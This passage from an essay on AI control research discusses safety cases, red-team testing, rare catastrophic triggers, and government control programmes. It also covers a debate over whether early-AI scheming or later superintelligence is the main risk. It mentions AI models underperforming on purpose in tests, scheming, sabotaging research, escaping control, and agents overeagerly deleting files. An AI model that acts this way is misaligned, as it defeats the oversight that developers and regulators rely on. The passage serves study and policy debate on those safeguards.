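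The failure also has to reflect the model's real ability. A model may fail because it needs a better prompt or because it is underperforming on purpose. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of the task and then testing it again, but they add that researchers don't yet understand well when such training brings out a model's full ability.

The red team will always miss some of the harmful strategies open to the model and its users. Developers can allow for this with a margin of safety, by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task. For example, if a model can't find a flaw in a simple practice program, a better prompt written later is unlikely to enable it to break into a bank.

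Test results also go out of date, because a model may learn during use or people may give it better tools. Developers can keep testing the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but only while its weights are secure.

A control argument also requires that the safeguards in use be the ones the evaluators tested. Even excellent test results for OpenAI's reasoning monitors would have provided no evidence about work that the monitors weren't running on.

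Trustworthiness arguments face a different difficulty, because they depend on how the model behaves in new situations. Suppose one conversation in a million makes a model behave catastrophically. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a case, but 100 million conversations with the public will include about 100. Clymer and colleagues call these rare triggers black swans. Restricting what the model can do protects against them even if nobody has found them.

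Developers who write their own safety case may overlook problems that would undermine it. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts prepare an opposing "risk case", so that regulators can put the system "on trial". They took the idea from the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. That inquiry proposed that evaluators concentrate on how a system might fail. A risk case for Google's plan could start with the unmonitored part of its agents' work.

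### Control in public research programmes

Control quickly became an established research subject. CSET reports that none of the research papers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 were about it. Less than a year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) made control one of three main areas of safety research, alongside assessing risks and developing trustworthy systems.

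That document used "control" broadly, for almost anything people do to manage a system after building it, including off switches, tracking AI-generated content and preparing society for disruption. Control in Redwood's sense was a small part of this, listed among ways to restrain very capable systems that may resist. The boundary between development and control also depended on what counted as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to either, much as Manheim and Homewood's factory inspector could be counted as part of the production line or as separate from it.

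The 2026 edition kept control but moved societal resilience into a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also moved the monitoring of AI across society to the new area, leaving control more focused on individual systems. Its new priorities include tests that models can't distinguish from real use and ways to verify AI systems that oversee other AI systems.

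The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats control mainly as a way to make AI usable in defence. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the plan says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends research on control, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and robustness to attack. Breaking Defense reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme, and that several departments would invite outside experts to attack AI systems and report what they find. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes that the plan is addressed mainly to government rather than private companies.

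Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, suggest how defence and intelligence agencies could put this into practice. The Pentagon already requires AI systems to be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways. Pistillo and Stix want agencies to test this by attacking the safeguards as well as the model. Agencies would decide in advance what results they required, begin with low-risk, unclassified work, and send a model back for further testing if it misbehaved. They could also require a model to pass before they award a full production contract. Setting the requirements beforehand is particularly useful because an agency that has already spent money on a model will be tempted to find its results acceptable.

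Since then, the White House has worked directly with AI companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with them on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". In September the administration announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In Britain, CSET notes, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute invited proposals on control.

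Much therefore depends on what companies themselves commit to. When CSET wrote its account in 2025, control had hardly appeared in the leading companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as models become more capable. Google DeepMind has labelled its plan "v0.1" and hopes to include it in its safety framework once the plan matures. Flynn told Kahn that much of the work was well underway and some of it was already in use.

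### Is scheming the wrong target?

Even a fully implemented plan might leave most of the risk from AI unaddressed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The case against AI control research* (Wentworth, 2025) that control addresses only a small share of that risk. Control researchers worry mainly about scheming by early, roughly human-level systems, but he expects most of the danger to come from the superintelligence that follows.

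Wentworth thinks Redwood's hope that early systems will help people align later ones is likely to fail even without scheming, because the early systems will produce "slop", work that looks right at first glance but is wrong. Developers can't safely test a method for aligning a superintelligence by building one, so they might believe they had solved the problem, go ahead, and discover the mistake too late. Safeguards against sabotage wouldn't help, because the errors wouldn't be deliberate.

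Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits but not a good argument for giving it less than about 20% of safety research effort. Preventing early systems from escaping or badly sabotaging research seems valuable on almost any view of what comes next. Shlegeris also counts getting useful research from scheming systems as part of control, and supports separate work on getting it from honest ones. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their disagreement but hadn't debated it fully. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

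A commenter on Wentworth's essay tried to quantify the choice by supposing that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving early AI and a 1% chance of surviving superintelligence, and that a billion dollars can improve one of these chances.

| Where the money goes | Survive early AI | Survive superintelligence | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
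| Alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both were worth the money. But in this example alignment improves the overall chance by 0.9 percentage points and control by only 0.05, which supports Wentworth's order of priorities. The result depends heavily on the pessimistic 1% figure. If each stage carried a 10% risk, and the money could halve either risk, control and alignment would be equally good investments.

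The table also leaves out the main benefit Redwood hopes for, that control in the early period makes the later period safer. If unsabotaged research raised the chance of surviving superintelligence only from 1% to 1.1%, the overall figure for control would be about 1.05%, and its gain would roughly triple. Alignment's gain would still be larger, but by much less.

Other commenters doubted that this benefit would appear, because developers could use the same controlled systems to build superintelligence faster, and safety research might then not catch up without a pause. Another worried that preventing small disasters would remove warnings that might persuade people to stop. But controlled systems could also help researchers produce convincing evidence of the danger. Shlegeris agrees that control "isn't a complete game plan".

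Most of the problems found in Google DeepMind's million tasks came from misunderstanding and overeagerness, which gives Wentworth some support. It also suggests that control can be useful against failures other than scheming. But slop in alignment research is much harder to catch than a deleted folder. If nobody can recognise the errors, a company can't measure how many its reviewers catch, and high coverage and a fast response don't help.
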